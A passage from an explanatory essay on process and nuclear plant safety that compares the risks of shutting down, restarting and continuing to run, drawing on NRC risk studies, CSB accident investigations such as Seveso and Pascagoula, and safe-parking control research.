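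In principle, operators can avoid the xenon delay by restarting within those first 35 to 40 minutes, because the neutrons then burn off the xenon. The adjuster rods move slowly, so they would have to decide within about 20 minutes. Finding the cause of a trip and ruling out a real fault usually takes longer. The training text therefore favours procedures that forbid operators from attempting such a quick restart, which "remove the temptation to take short cuts." These procedures delay the restart by more than a day to avoid a hurried decision. Holding the reactor at 60 percent power or more, when it is safe, avoids the problem.

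Other reactors have more reactivity in reserve. A text on the IAEA's training site explains that a reactor with enough reserve can start even when the xenon is at its peak, while one without it may have to wait 25 to 35 hours. The reserve shrinks as the fuel burns up, so a reactor that could restart at any time with fresh fuel may have to wait later on. According to *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, designers normally limit the neutron flux in power reactors so that the reactors can restart in good time. With a lower flux, less iodine collects in the fuel, and so less xenon forms after a shutdown.

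A planned shutdown can reduce the delay further. Rosztoczy and Weaver (1964) calculated the best way to shut down reactors with a very high neutron flux and found that fairly simple sequences considerably lower the xenon peak. A scram leaves operators no time for such a sequence. About three days after shutdown, the core is practically free of xenon, according to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993). A restart then begins with more reactivity than usual, so operators have to compensate with another absorber until the xenon builds up again.

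### How long do reactors stay off?

Xenon sets a minimum time before some reactors can restart, but repairs and checks often take longer. NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* describes the official US record of scrams since 2011, which users can sort by year, month, plant and site. The record covers how often reactors scram, not how long they stay off.

NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tracker built on NRC reports, shows that reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to 95 percent power after a scram over the last five years. An outage of that length would cost a 1,000 MW plant 10.6 million dollars in sales, about twice the 5 million dollar stopping cost assumed in the earlier example.

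The average may not represent an ordinary trip. If nine reactors return after three days, each costing its owner 2.9 million dollars in lost sales, and a tenth needs 83 days to replace a damaged transformer, the average outage is 11 days. The NRC publishes every US reactor's power level daily, so an analyst could check the tracker's figure and calculate the median, which would be more useful for estimating C.

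### How dangerous is a restart?

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates serious chemical accidents. Its *Safety Digest* on startups and shutdowns reports that accidents and other process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation, and that half of such incidents in refining happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

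Both numbers are old. CSB took the first from a 1995 guidebook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored group. The guidebook cites a 1992 edition of Marsh McLennan's *Large Property Damage Losses in the Hydrocarbon-Chemical Industries*. A collection of large property losses can leave out accidents that killed people but did little damage to equipment. Plants have also changed a lot since 1992. The second number comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article on a trade website, and covers only refining.

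It is also unclear whether "five times more often" refers to incidents per hour or total incidents. Suppose startups take up 1 percent of a plant's time. If the hourly rate is five times higher, startups account for only about 5 percent of all incidents. If the total is five times higher, they account for 83 percent, and an hour of startup is about 500 times as dangerous as an hour of normal running. CSB also reports that most incidents happen during startup. With a fivefold hourly rate, that would be true only if startups took up more than a sixth of the plant's time, which is hard to believe for most continuous plants.

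Suppose a plant in normal operation has a 500-million-dollar accident once in a thousand years, an expected loss of about 1,400 dollars a day. If accidents are five times as likely during startup, the expected loss from a day of startup is about 7,000 dollars, which is negligible next to 960,000 dollars of lost sales. If they are 500 times as likely, it is nearly 700,000 dollars, and restart risk becomes one of the largest parts of C.

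Bridges and Bridges, citing studies by regulators and industry analysts, put the share of major accidents that happen during startup, shutdown and online maintenance above 70 percent. They work for a consultancy that sells hazard reviews of such operations, so they have an interest in a high number. All these figures still suggest that restarting is more dangerous per hour than running, though they differ on how much more.

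Their convincing explanation is that operators do more by hand during a startup, have less practice at it, and may not have every protection layer available. A trip for low flow, for example, would stop every startup because the flow begins at zero, so designers often let operators bypass it for the first few minutes. At the Jubail plant, the review team found no adequate protection against a runaway in the acetylene reactors during heating. An operator who raised the temperature too quickly could have burst a reactor and killed several people. The team also found that operators could let liquid refrigerant into two cooling systems before the pressure was high enough. The liquid could then chill the steel, which becomes brittle below −29°C, to −40°C in one system and −89°C in the other.

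The review produced 115 safety recommendations, of which 42 came from the five days spent on procedures for startup, shutdown and maintenance. The consultants themselves estimated that those 42 accounted for 80 percent of the reduction in risk.

### Augusta, Institute and the checks before a restart

In March 2001, operators at BP Amoco's plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, tried to start a production unit but ran into mechanical trouble downstream of the reactor. They diverted the partly reacted plastic to a catch tank provided for this purpose, which received an unusually large amount. The plastic began to decompose, and the gas it gave off made it foam up into the connecting pipes, where it hardened and plugged the vent. The trapped gas built up pressure in the tank. About 12 hours after the startup attempt, workers tried to open the tank's cover. It blew off and hot plastic burst out,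 killing three of them, and a cloud of vapour then caught fire.

The accident happened in the catch tank, which was part of the fallback for a failed startup and was meant to make stopping easier. CSB found that the company had not adequately analysed the tank's hazards or properly documented how it worked.

In August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded and killed two people at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, while a unit was restarting after a long planned outage. The company had upgraded the unit's control system and replaced the vessel, a residue treater of about 17,000 litres, in which a reaction ran away during the restart. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the company had not applied its usual pre-startup safety review to the new control system, had not tested and calibrated the equipment, and had not trained operators well enough to use the new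 controls. The outage had given the company time to do this work.

A plant still needs monitoring long after it shuts down. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after the company shut it down, injuring three workers. Workers thought they had isolated the column, but steam leaked through closed valves and slowly heated about 4,500 litres of chemicals left inside until they decomposed. The CSB recommends monitoring temperature and pressure in idle equipment and setting out in advance when operators should empty it.

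To restart the example tank after a trip, operators would follow its emergency-restart procedure and check valve positions against a list. Technicians would test any new or repaired controls before feed enters the tank, and staff would review any change to the procedure as carefully as a change to the equipment. CSB also wants experienced technical staff on hand during startup and limits on working hours so that tired people don't run it. It doesn't want operators to bypass critical safety devices while they look for a fault.

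If anyone has to open a pipe or vessel first, one closed valve isn't enough because it may leak, as the steam valves did at Pascagoula. Workers can close two valves in a row and open a drain between them, insert a solid plate, or disconnect the pipe. When they can't confirm that a vessel is free of pressure, CSB recommends that they stop work until more senior managers have reviewed the job. At Augusta, where the vent was plugged and the tank was full of hardened plastic, following that recommendation could have kept workers from opening the cover.

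## When is stopping more dangerous than carrying on?

Shutting a plant down relies on equipment that stands idle during normal running, such as backup cooling pumps. If that equipment is broken, it may be safer to keep the plant running. On 12 February 1982, Unit 1 of the McGuire nuclear plant in North Carolina lost its high-head injection pumps, which can force water into the reactor at full pressure. The plant's operating rules called for a fairly rapid shutdown when such equipment was out of service, but the shutdown itself could require those pumps.

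A regional office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the problem. The NRC's *Issue 59* describes concerns that the rules might force a reactor that was otherwise running normally into a less safe condition, or push it all the way to cold shutdown when hot shutdown would be better.

### A first estimate

Analysts at Pacific Northwest Laboratory roughly compared the risks of shutting down and continuing to run a boiling-water reactor that had lost both of its high-pressure backup water supplies. The main danger was then a loss of feedwater, the normal supply. They estimated a 0.0025 chance that a shutdown would itself interrupt the feedwater. A running reactor lost feedwater about 0.58 times a year, or 0.0016 times a day, so a day of running was less likely to interrupt the supply than a shutdown was.

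The estimated core-melt frequency was 3.5 per million reactor-years for shutting down and 2.2 for continuing to run during a one-day repair. For a two-day repair, the estimate for running rose to 4.3, so shutting down was safer. The two estimates are equal when the repair takes about 1.6 days.

The figure of 0.0025 is weak. The analysts started from 0.07 feedwater disturbances a year during startups and shutdowns and assumed 12 shutdowns a year, which gives 0.006 per shutdown. They rounded this up to 0.01, then halved it twice to allow for milder disturbances and for those during startup. Without the rounding, the result is about 0.0015, and shutting down becomes slightly safer than running for even one day. NRC itself concluded that the results were sensitive to the assumptions and the data.

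By then the NRC had adopted a rule that lets a plant's operator depart from the operating rules in an emergency. It decided against detailed guidance on when to do so, because it meant the rule to give flexibility in situations nobody could anticipate. It also doubted that a longer repair time would solve a case like McGuire, because the repair may take longer than any limit the rules set, and the plant then has to shut down without the pumps. In 2011 the agency confirmed that it would not pursue the issue further.

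### Grand Gulf: run or shut down during the repair?

Mankamo and colleagues made a far more detailed comparison in their 1993 study of Grand Gulf, a 1,250 MW boiling-water reactor. They used a method first developed for a Finnish nuclear plant and examined two systems that the reactor needs after shutdown. The residual heat removal system takes decay heat out of the reactor, and the standby service water system carries that heat to a cooling tower. The service water system also cools the emergency diesel generators and the emergency pump rooms, so losing it disables much of the other safety equipment.

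Each system consists of parallel sets of pumps and valves, called trains. Grand Gulf has two trains that can remove decay heat and three service-water trains, one of them smaller and reserved for a single emergency pump. The rules gave the plant three days to repair one service-water train that was out of order, but required it to start shutting down immediately if both of the larger ones were.

The researchers compared the chance of core damage before a fault was repaired under two options. Operators could keep the reactor at full power while technicians made the repair, or shut down at once and finish the repair in cold shutdown.

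If the reactor keeps running, it needs the broken system only if something else forces a shutdown before the repair is finished. The study estimates that the chance of this is typically less than 1 percent during an average repair. Shutting down makes it certain that the weakened equipment will have to remove the reactor's decay heat.

The researchers divided the shutdown into phases. Reducing the power takes about three hours, and cooling the reactor enough to start the low-pressure heat-removal system takes about four more. The risk peaks during these hours because standby systems have to start and the changes in power and pressure can trigger new faults, such as the loss of the condenser. Afterwards the risk usually falls because the fuel produces less heat, so operators have longer to recover if another system fails.

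To account for this, the model compares the time available with how long repairs usually take. Steam from the reactor can go into a large pool inside the containment, for example. If nothing cools that pool from the moment of shutdown, it reaches its temperature limit after 9.2 hours. The model estimates the chance that workers restore cooling before then. In simplified form, the two totals are:

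risk of running = sum of (frequency of each event × chance that the plant fails to cope) × average repair time

risk of shutting down = sum of (chance of each event during the shutdown × chance that the plant fails to cope)

The table gives the results. The third and fourth columns are the chances of core damage, per 100 million such repairs.

| Failed trains | Risk per hour of running, compared with normal | Keep running | Shut down | Ratio | Break-even repair time |
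|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service-water | 7 times | 2.3 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 3 days |
| Two service-water | 160 times | 45 | 96 | 2.1 | 3 days |
| Three service-water | 3,600 times | 1,100 | 3,300 | 3.0 | 14 days |
| One heat-removal | 1.1 times | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 2 days |
| Two heat-removal | 1.7 times | 0.61 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6 days |

Shutting down is the riskier choice in every row because an average repair takes only about half a day, well short of the break-even time. With all three service-water trains out of order, the chance of core damage is high either way, at about 1 in 90,000 if the plant keeps running and 1 in 30,000 if it shuts down. The risk also stays high for days after the shutdown, because the reactor has lost its main ways of coping with failures of grid power and compressed air, which the model assumes are more frequent in a shut-down plant.

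These situations are uncommon, so they make up a small part of the plant's total risk. In the model, a single service-water train fails about once every two years, and all three fail together about once in 500 years. Shutting down every time would add about 5 percent to the plant's yearly risk of core damage, while continuing to run during every repair would add just under 2 percent.

### The break-even repair time

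The comparison comes down to three quantities. Let rc be the daily risk of continuing to run with the fault, rs the daily risk once the plant is shut down, and S the one-off risk of getting from full power to shutdown. For a repair that takes t days:

risk of running = rc × t

risk of shutting down = S + rs × t

The two are equal when rc × t = S + rs × t, which gives:

t = S / (rc − rs)

These numbers are illustrative but close to those for one failed service-water train. If the shutdown itself carries a risk (S) of 45 in a billion, continuing to run carries 40 in a billion per day (rc) and staying shut down carries 25 in a billion per day (rs), the break-even time is 45 / (40 − 25), or 3 days. For a half-day repair, the risk is 20 in a billion if the plant keeps running and about 58 in a billion if it shuts down. For a six-day repair, the risks are 240 and 195 in a billion.

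If the plant is at least as dangerous per day when shut down as when running, staying shut down never makes up for the risk of shutting down, so there is no break-even time. With three failed trains, Grand Gulf was in this position for the first several days, which is why its break-even time is as long as 14 days. Treating daily risk as constant is therefore a simplification.

The Grand Gulf comparison ends when the repair is finished, so it leaves out the risk of restarting the plant. In the illustration, a restart risk of 15 in a billion would raise S to 60 and the break-even time to 4 days.

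The same formula applies to a chemical plant whose flare is out of service. The plant may hardly need the flare during steady operation, but a shutdown sends large amounts of gas to it. S is then high, and it may be better to repair the flare before shutting down.

### Deciding when nobody knows how long the repair will take

The break-even time applies to the remaining repair time, because neither choice can undo the risk already taken. If a repair has lasted three days and needs two more hours, finishing it at full power is safer than shutting down. If a repair will clearly take a week, the operators should shut down straight away.

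A rule that lets the plant run for three days and then requires a shutdown can expose it to the risks of both running and shutting down. For a seven-day repair in the illustration, shutting down at once carries a risk of 45 + 7 × 25 = 220 in a billion. Running for three days first raises the risk to 3 × 40 + 45 + 4 × 25 = 265 in a billion, nearly as much as the 280 from running all week.

Mankamo and colleagues therefore recommended splitting the two days allowed for repairs. With two or three service-water trains out of order, technicians would spend the first day on diagnosis and quick repairs. The plant would then keep running if they expected to have a train working by the end of the second day, and otherwise begin to shut down immediately. The researchers opposed extensions near the end of the two days. An extension makes sense if the remaining work really will take two hours, but if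 it takes longer, the plant takes on more risk at full power and may still have to shut down.

Technicians can also use the first day to test the other trains. The results in the table assume that the remaining trains work, but whatever broke one may have broken the others. After a single service-water train fails, the study estimates a 7.9 percent chance that one more has failed and a 1.8 percent chance that both others have. Averaged over these possibilities, the risk of continuing to run is about 12 times as high as when the other trains are known to work. Roughly three quarters of that risk comes from the 1.8 percent chance that no train works.

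Even so, the researchers didn't want technicians to start testing immediately in every case. A test can break a worn pump, or someone may leave a valve in the wrong position afterwards. Testing also takes people away from the repair. They recommended testing by the end of the first day if the train was still broken, and using a diagnostic check instead of a full test where possible.

### How far can anyone trust these results?

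The Grand Gulf study models one plant, mostly using generic failure data. It leaves out fires and floods, which probably add more risk at full power than during shutdown, so its results may favour running too much. It also leaves out mistakes in setting valves during shutdown, which would make shutdown look safer than it is. The study assumes that repairs go just as quickly when the same staff are also shutting the plant down.

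Mankamo, Kim and Samanta thought the twofold to threefold differences for service water might be insignificant given these uncertainties. The abstract of their 1995 journal article, *Probabilistic Analysis of Limiting Conditions for Operation Action Requirements*, also describes the risk of shutting down as possibly comparable to that of running, or even higher. The results are a good reason to doubt that an immediate shutdown is always safest, but they are weak evidence that running is safer in any particular case.

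Turning such results into rules also creates a problem. The break-even time is 14 days with three failed trains but only 3 days with one. If the rules followed these numbers, a plant that couldn't repair one train in time could gain 11 days by declaring the other two broken as well. The researchers therefore recommended shorter limits as failures increase, with three days for one service-water train and two days for two or three. For the less critical heat-removal trains, they suggested seven days for one and three days for both.

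*Technical Specification Action Requirements for AFW System Failures*, a later study by an overlapping team (Mankamo, Kim and colleagues), found larger differences in pressurised-water reactors. For four designs, it compared shutting down with continuing to run while the auxiliary feedwater system was repaired. This system supplies the steam generators with water when the main supply is lost. For a 24-hour repair, the calculated risk of shutting down was higher in every case.

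| Plant | Risk of shutting down divided by risk of running |
|---|---|
| Surry 1 | 4 to 8 |
| San Onofre 3 | 13 to 18 |
| Sequoyah 1 | 14 to 23 |
| System 80+ (a newer design) | 45 to 311 |

Surry normally uses its main feedwater pumps to remove heat after a shutdown, which probably explains why it has the lowest ratios of shutdown risk to running risk. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean great danger. When one motor-driven pump fails in the System 80+ design, shutting down is about 300 times as risky as continuing to run, but continuing to run is only 1.7 times as risky as usual.

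In most cases the differences were larger than the usual uncertainty in such calculations, so Mankamo and colleagues thought the conclusion probably held for operating pressurised-water reactors in general. The rules at these plants already differed. If all three auxiliary feedwater trains failed, Surry had to shut down immediately, while San Onofre and Sequoyah had to start repairs immediately.

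### Hot shutdown instead of cold

Some US rules have since changed, though mainly on how far to shut down. Many operating rules used to require cold shutdown if a repair took too long, in the belief that this was the safest condition. According to the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specifications* (2006), the agency and the industry recognised in the late 1980s and early 1990s that this belief was incorrect.

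The notice lets boiling-water plants apply for permission to stay in hot shutdown during selected repairs, as long as they assess and manage the risk. In hot shutdown, the reactor still makes enough steam to drive backup pumps that don't depend on electric motors, and the normal condenser can keep removing heat. Operators also avoid switching to the low-pressure cooling system, a step during which they have made mistakes.

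The technical case came from the industry. The BWR Owners' Group's *Technical Justification to Support Risk-Informed Modification to Selected Required Action End States* (2000) adapted a risk model of one typical plant to compare the two states. It still favored cold shutdown in several situations, such as when the steam-driven pumps were broken or operators couldn't control the reactor's pressure properly. The owners also had a financial interest in the change, estimating that each avoided cold shutdown would save 8 to 16 hours and $250,000 to $750,000.

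NRC allowed plants to stay in hot shutdown only for short repairs, in most cases after the failure of a single train, and for no more than seven days. During the consultation, the industry asked NRC to treat the seven days as a description of what plants could practically do rather than a limit, and NRC refused.

These limits matter because the safer state depends on which equipment still works. The Grand Gulf study reached the opposite conclusion for a more serious fault. With two service-water trains out of order, the risk of core damage was about twice as high in hot shutdown as in cold shutdown, where operators could use an alternative cooling system that doesn't work at high pressure. Mankamo and colleagues therefore advised operators to pass through hot shutdown quickly.

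The change also leaves most of the risk of the transition in place. In the Grand Gulf calculation for two failed trains, about 80 percent of that risk came from reducing power to reach hot shutdown, and the rest came from going on to cold shutdown. A plant in McGuire's position still has to reduce its power without the pumps it may need, unless its operators use the emergency rule.

### Seveso: a batch left for the weekend

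Chemical plants have had accidents after operators stopped a process partway. In 1976, operators at Seveso in Italy interrupted a batch meant to produce trichlorophenol, which is used in herbicides and disinfectants. They had reacted the ingredients in a solvent, ethylene glycol, and started to distil the solvent off.

According to ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, the operators had removed only 15 percent of the solvent by the end of the shift, instead of the usual 50 percent. They stopped the stirrer and let air back into the vessel, which had been under vacuum. They added no water to the mixture and left the unit unsupervised for the weekend. Six and a half hours later, at 12:37 on Saturday 10 July, the pressure burst a safety disc.

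HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976* reports that the release lasted about 20 minutes. The cloud contained dioxin, which is highly toxic, and drifted towards a town of about 17,000 people. Marsh (2023), in *Batch Reactor Toxic Material Release*, reports about 500 people injured and no deaths.

The heat that started the runaway probably came from the vessel itself. Very hot steam had heated its walls, according to an article published by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers. The liquid filled only about a third of the vessel, to a depth of 1.25 metres, so the bare steel above it was still at about 300°C. Experiments showed that this steel could heat a thin layer at the surface of an unstirred liquid to between 220 and 230°C.

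With the stirrer running, the same heat would hardly have mattered. If the hot layer was 1 centimetre thick and 65°C hotter than the liquid below, mixing it in would have warmed the whole batch by about half a degree. Without stirring, the top layer could start to react and then heat the liquid beneath it. Nobody understood this mechanism before the accident. People thought a runaway needed more than 230°C, but in later experiments the mixture began to give off heat at about 180°C.

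The plant's instructions called for leaving the batch less sensitive to heat from the walls. Finishing the distillation as planned, or stirring and cooling the batch before everyone left, would probably have been safer than stopping where the operators did. Seveso is therefore evidence against abandoning a shutdown halfway, but it provides little evidence about whether a completed shutdown would have been dangerous.

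### Pascagoula: five weeks of slow heating

The 2002 explosion at First Chemical in Pascagoula developed much more slowly. The column contained mononitrotoluene, a chemical related to TNT and used to make dyes. Leaking steam heated the mononitrotoluene, which formed unstable compounds that sped up the reaction further.

CSB's *Investigators Present Final Report on First Chemical Corp Explosion* (2003) reports that the plant's operators did not know a reaction was taking place. The blast threw a six-ton piece of the column about 300 metres, into a neighbouring plant, where it landed near a crude oil tank. In CSB's *Board to Conduct Full Investigation of First Chem Explosion* (2002), the lead investigator credits "luck alone" with preventing a major chemical release.

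The alternative here was to empty the column rather than keep distilling. If the unit had kept running normally, people would have continued to watch its temperature, but the hazard would have remained.

### How long can a stopped plant wait?

Seveso, Pascagoula and a shut-down reactor have the same problem. The stopped equipment still contains energy, or material that can release it, and the danger grows if nobody removes that energy or watches for signs of heating. The energy came from hot steel and an unfinished batch of reactants at Seveso, and from the chemical and the leaking steam at Pascagoula. In a reactor, it comes from decay heat. Holding a unit in standby can create the same danger, as happened at the Torrance refinery in California in 2015.

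A simple estimate shows how often someone needs to check:

time until the hazard = heat needed to reach the dangerous temperature / net rate of heating

Warming the example tank's 5,000 litres from 80°C to 150°C takes 700,000 kJ. If a leaking steam valve supplies half a kilowatt more than the tank loses to its surroundings, that heat alone would bring the tank to 150°C in about 16 days. The real time would be shorter because slow decomposition below 150°C also adds heat. Daily temperature readings would show the rise in time to act, but monthly readings might not.

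The estimate also assumes that the vessel warms evenly, which it may not do when unstirred. At Seveso, a thermometer deep in the liquid could have shown a safe temperature while the surface was already reacting. If nobody can measure the hottest part of a stopped vessel, it is safer to keep stirring until its walls have cooled, or to empty it before people leave.

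## Can a plant fall back without stopping completely?

Plants have several fallbacks short of a full shutdown. These fallbacks reduce the hazard while keeping some production going, or at least shorten the restart. The table lists them for the example tank, roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Fallback | What happens at the tank | What production loses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit a setpoint | The controller may no longer aim for the highest temperatures or feed rates | Some speed or yield |
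| Reduce throughput | The feed pump runs at half speed | Half the output |
| Isolate one unit | The tank stops, and its neighbours run on stored material | The tank's output, and more if the stored material runs out |
| Recirculate | Pumps send liquid around a loop, with no fresh feed and no product leaving | All output, but flows and temperatures stay near normal |
| Hold hot | The feed stops, while stirring and temperature control continue | All output, but the tank needs no reheating |
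| Shut down | The reaction runs out, and operators cool and empty the tank | All output, plus a full restart |

The order depends on the plant. The buffer tank in the earlier example fills in one hour if its outflow stops completely, but in two hours if the outflow continues at half its normal rate.

A mild fallback can also create a hazard. For example, if the temperature limit is lowered without also lowering the feed limit, unreacted material accumulates. A tank on hot hold produces nothing but still contains all the material that could feed a runaway reaction. The trip therefore has to remain available as a backup for all of these fallbacks.

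### Cutting a reactor's power without a scram

Many pressurised-water reactors can perform a runback, a fast automatic power reduction that avoids a scram. Suppose a reactor producing 3,000 MW of heat boils 1,700 kg of water a second in its steam generators, and one of its two main feedwater pumps fails. If the other pump can deliver 1,100 kg a second, the water in the steam generators falls by 600 kg a second. If they started with 30 tonnes above the level that triggers a scram, the reactor scrams after 50 seconds. If the power drops to 60 percent before then, the steam generators need only 1,020 kg a second, and the remaining pump can keep up.

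System 80, an American reactor design, has a power cutback system for this purpose. It drops only a chosen group of control rods into the core. Hwang and Ahn (1993), in *An Expanded Use of Reactor Power Cutback System to Avoid Reactor Trips*, describe how it can handle the loss of one of two main feedwater pumps or the loss of the electrical load without a trip. They also studied whether it could avoid a trip when a single control rod slips too far into the core.

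Engineers tested both of the original cases at full power on Units 3 and 4 of the Yonggwang plant in South Korea. They stopped a feedwater pump in one test and cut the plant's output until it supplied only its own equipment in the other. Seo, Sohn and Lee report in *Simulation of Reactor Power Cutback System Tests for YGN 3 and 4* that both units met all the acceptance criteria and settled at reduced power without a trip. If the control systems had not worked properly, low water in the steam generators or high reactor pressure would have tripped the reactor. These results come from real plants, although the staff knew the tests were coming.

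After a loss of load, a plant usually sends its surplus steam straight to the condenser through bypass valves. At several Westinghouse-type plants in Korea, a 4.5 percent power increase reduced the share of steam the bypass could take from 70 to 64 percent, and the plants could then no longer drop from full power to supplying only themselves. Yi and Song (2018), in *A Study on the Application of the Reactor Power Cutback System*, consider a reactor shutdown inevitable at plants of this type after a total loss of load, and argue that adding a cutback system would save money.

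*Concept Development of Core Protection Calculator with Trip Avoidance*, a 2020 proposal, goes further. When the core protection system, which calculates how close the fuel is to overheating, detects a problem, it would first cut power and then trip the reactor if needed. Between 1986 and 2018, 31 reactor trips in Korea were related to core protection, about one a year, and a cutback would not have prevented all of them. The proposal rests on a computer model. Designers would also have to show that if the cutback failed, the reactor would still have time to trip before any fuel was damaged.

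### Safe-parking after a valve fails

The designers of a power cutback choose in advance roughly where the reactor should settle. Choosing that point is harder when a fault has disabled one of the controller's actuators, such as a valve or pump. Gandhi and Mhaskar, in *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems* (2008), propose a way to choose a temporary operating point for the plant to hold during the repair.

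After some faults, the remaining actuators can't hold the process at its normal operating point. If the controller keeps driving the process toward that point, the process may reach a state from which it can't return even after the repair. One proposed controller instead looks for another equilibrium, a combination of temperature and concentration that the remaining actuators can hold steady.

The process can reach that point only if its current conditions are inside the point's stability region. This is the set of conditions from which a controller can bring the process to its target and keep it close, given how far each valve can open. Each target has its own stability region, and losing a valve usually makes that region smaller.

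A safe-park point has to pass two tests:

- At the moment of failure, the process must be inside the stability region of the parking point, calculated for the remaining actuators. Otherwise the controller may be unable to get there.
- The parking point must be inside the stability region of normal operation, calculated for all the actuators. Otherwise the controller may be unable to get back.

To estimate a stability region, engineers use a function V that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. Du, Nease and Mhaskar, in *Integrated Fault Diagnosis and Robust Safe-Parking for Fault-Tolerant Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2011), use this one for the normal operating point of a simulated reactor:

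V = 0.772 × (concentration error)² + 0.0004 × (temperature error)²

An error of 1 kmol per cubic metre therefore counts as much as an error of 44 K. The engineers find all the conditions in which some permitted valve setting makes V fall. They then take the largest region of the form V ≤ c that fits inside this set. A process that starts there can't leave, because V would have to rise first. This estimate may be smaller than the true region, so the controller may also recover from some conditions outside it.

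With u(t) for the control action at time t, the switching rule is:

u(t) = normal controller, before the failure

u(t) = parking controller, from the failure until the repair

u(t) = normal controller, after the repair

Gandhi and Mhaskar's proof of this simple rule requires the whole stability region of the parking point to lie inside that of normal operation. The normal controller can then take over whenever the repair is finished. If only the two tests hold, the process may be outside the normal region when the repair is finished, and the parking controller must keep running until the process is back inside. Engineers can calculate the regions before the plant runs, but they can check the process's position only when the fault occurs. A handover from an AI controller to a simpler one depends on that position in the same way.

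### Choosing between parking points

Several points may pass both tests. Gandhi and Mhaskar compare them by cost:

J = Jtr + Js + Jr

Jtr is the cost of reaching the parking point, Js the cost of running there, and Jr the cost of returning to normal. Jtr and Jr add up the process's distance from its target and the actuator effort during each move. Js can include lost revenue and the cost of extra processing downstream. The computer has to estimate Jtr after the fault, because Jtr depends on the state of the process when the fault occurred.

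The sum doesn't include the length of the repair, so Gandhi and Mhaskar suggest giving Js more weight for a long repair and Jr more weight for a short one. Suppose point A costs $10,000 to reach and leave and $2,000 an hour to stay at, while point B costs $30,000 to reach and leave and $1,000 an hour to stay at. A is cheaper for repairs shorter than 20 hours, and B is cheaper for longer ones.

### The simulated reactor

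Gandhi and Mhaskar tested the method on a simulated reactor that turns substance A into substance B and gives off heat. The controller can heat or cool the reactor at up to 32 kW and vary the concentration of A in the feed. The normal operating point is unstable, so the reactor drifts away from it without constant control. About 10 seconds into the simulation, while the reactor is still approaching this point, the heating valve fails shut, and the remaining actuators can't hold the reactor there.

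| Point | A in the reactor (kmol per m³) | Temperature | What happens after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.447 | 393 K (120°C) | |
| Moment of failure | 0.998 | 394 K | |
| Parking point S1 | 1.05 | 396 K | The reactor can't return to normal |
| Parking point S2 | 0.93 | 393 K | The reactor returns to normal |

The heating valve works again after 8 minutes. S1 lies outside the stability region of normal operation, so it is a bad place to wait. An operator could easily miss this, because the reactor runs steadily at both S1 and S2, and the two differ by only 3 K and 0.12 kmol per cubic metre.

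A third point, S3, also allows the reactor to return. The quick cost estimates were 2,406 for S2 and 1,209 for S3, in arbitrary units. The full simulation gave 4,072 and 1,105, so the estimates were right that S3 costs less, but about 40 percent too low for S2.

"Safe" here means only that the process passes the two tests, which show that it can reach the parking point and return. Only a separate hazard analysis can show whether it is safe to wait there. Without the heater, a more concentrated feed has to keep the reactor warm, and at S2 the reactor contains about twice as much unreacted A as in normal operation. If the cooling then failed, the reaction would have about twice as much heat left to release. The exact factor is doubtful because the published numbers for S2 don't fit the paper's own equations. The ratio of reacted to unreacted A should be constant at a given temperature and flow,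 but it is 0.63 at the normal point and 0.37 at S2. If the stated feed and temperature are right, the reactor still contains about 1.7 times the normal amount of unreacted A.

### What if the plant differs from the model?

The original method assumes that the failed valve moves to a known fail-safe position, but a real valve may stick partway. Du, Nease and Mhaskar removed this assumption. In their method, the computer works out where the valve is stuck by comparing the measured changes in the reactor with the model. Engineers prepare parking points for several valve positions in advance, each with a margin for error.

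In the simulation, the cooling valve sticks while the cooling system is removing 11.6 kW of heat. The computer raises its first alarm three minutes later but waits for four in a row before acting. By then, seven and a half minutes after the failure, it has estimated the cooling at between 10.6 and 13.9 kW. It chooses a parking point designed for 7.9 to 14.9 kW, and the reactor later returns to normal. Without safe-parking, the reactor becomes unstable.

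The wait makes a false alarm less likely to disrupt production, but the reactor cools by 38 K in the meantime. The diagnosis may have added to the cooling, because the computer turns the heater off after the first alarm. The process has to be inside the parking point's stability region when the computer confirms the fault, so a slow diagnosis can rule out a point that would have worked earlier.

In his thesis, *A safe-parking framework to handle faults in nonlinear process systems*, Gandhi (2010) acknowledges that the original method also assumes a precise model and measurements of every relevant condition, and he relaxes both assumptions. Allowing for errors in the model makes the stability region smaller, so fewer parking points qualify. When some conditions can't be measured, software estimates them from the rest. In one simulation, the controller chose a parking point before these estimates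 had settled and couldn't reach it. In another, it waited for the estimates to settle and reached its parking point.

These extensions still need a limit on how wrong the model can be. In the simulation by Du and colleagues, the design allowed for a 1.5 percent error in the speed of the main reaction and a 5 K disturbance in the feed temperature, and the simulated plant had 0.5 percent and 3 K. Fouling or a wrong delivery of feed could exceed such limits, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

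A parked unit also affects the units connected to it. For units in series, Gandhi and Mhaskar, in *A Safe-parking framework for plant-wide fault-tolerant control* (2009), therefore require that the next unit be able to compensate for the change in what it receives. If no parking point meets this requirement, the controller has to park both units together. Gandhi's thesis includes a simulation of each case with two connected reactors. The method assumes that each unit depends only on the one before it, so it doesn't cover plants that recycle material to an earlier unit. The results for all these versions come from simulations, which don't test whether valves, seals and alarms in a real plant would work while a unit is parked.

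### Torrance: two days in "Safe Park"

The ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California, had a standby mode called Safe Park, unrelated to the method above, for the unit that uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into gasoline. The powder circulates between a reactor full of oil vapour and a regenerator, where air burns off the residue. Exhaust from the regenerator passes through an electrostatic precipitator, which collects dust on electrically charged plates and produces sparks as it works.

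On 16 February 2015 at 12:50 pm, strong vibration in a turbine called the expander triggered an automatic move to Safe Park. The control system stopped the oil feed and the air blower, closed the valves between the reactor and the regenerator, and sent steam into the reactor. Oil kept circulating in the distillation column next to the reactor, and the precipitator stayed on.

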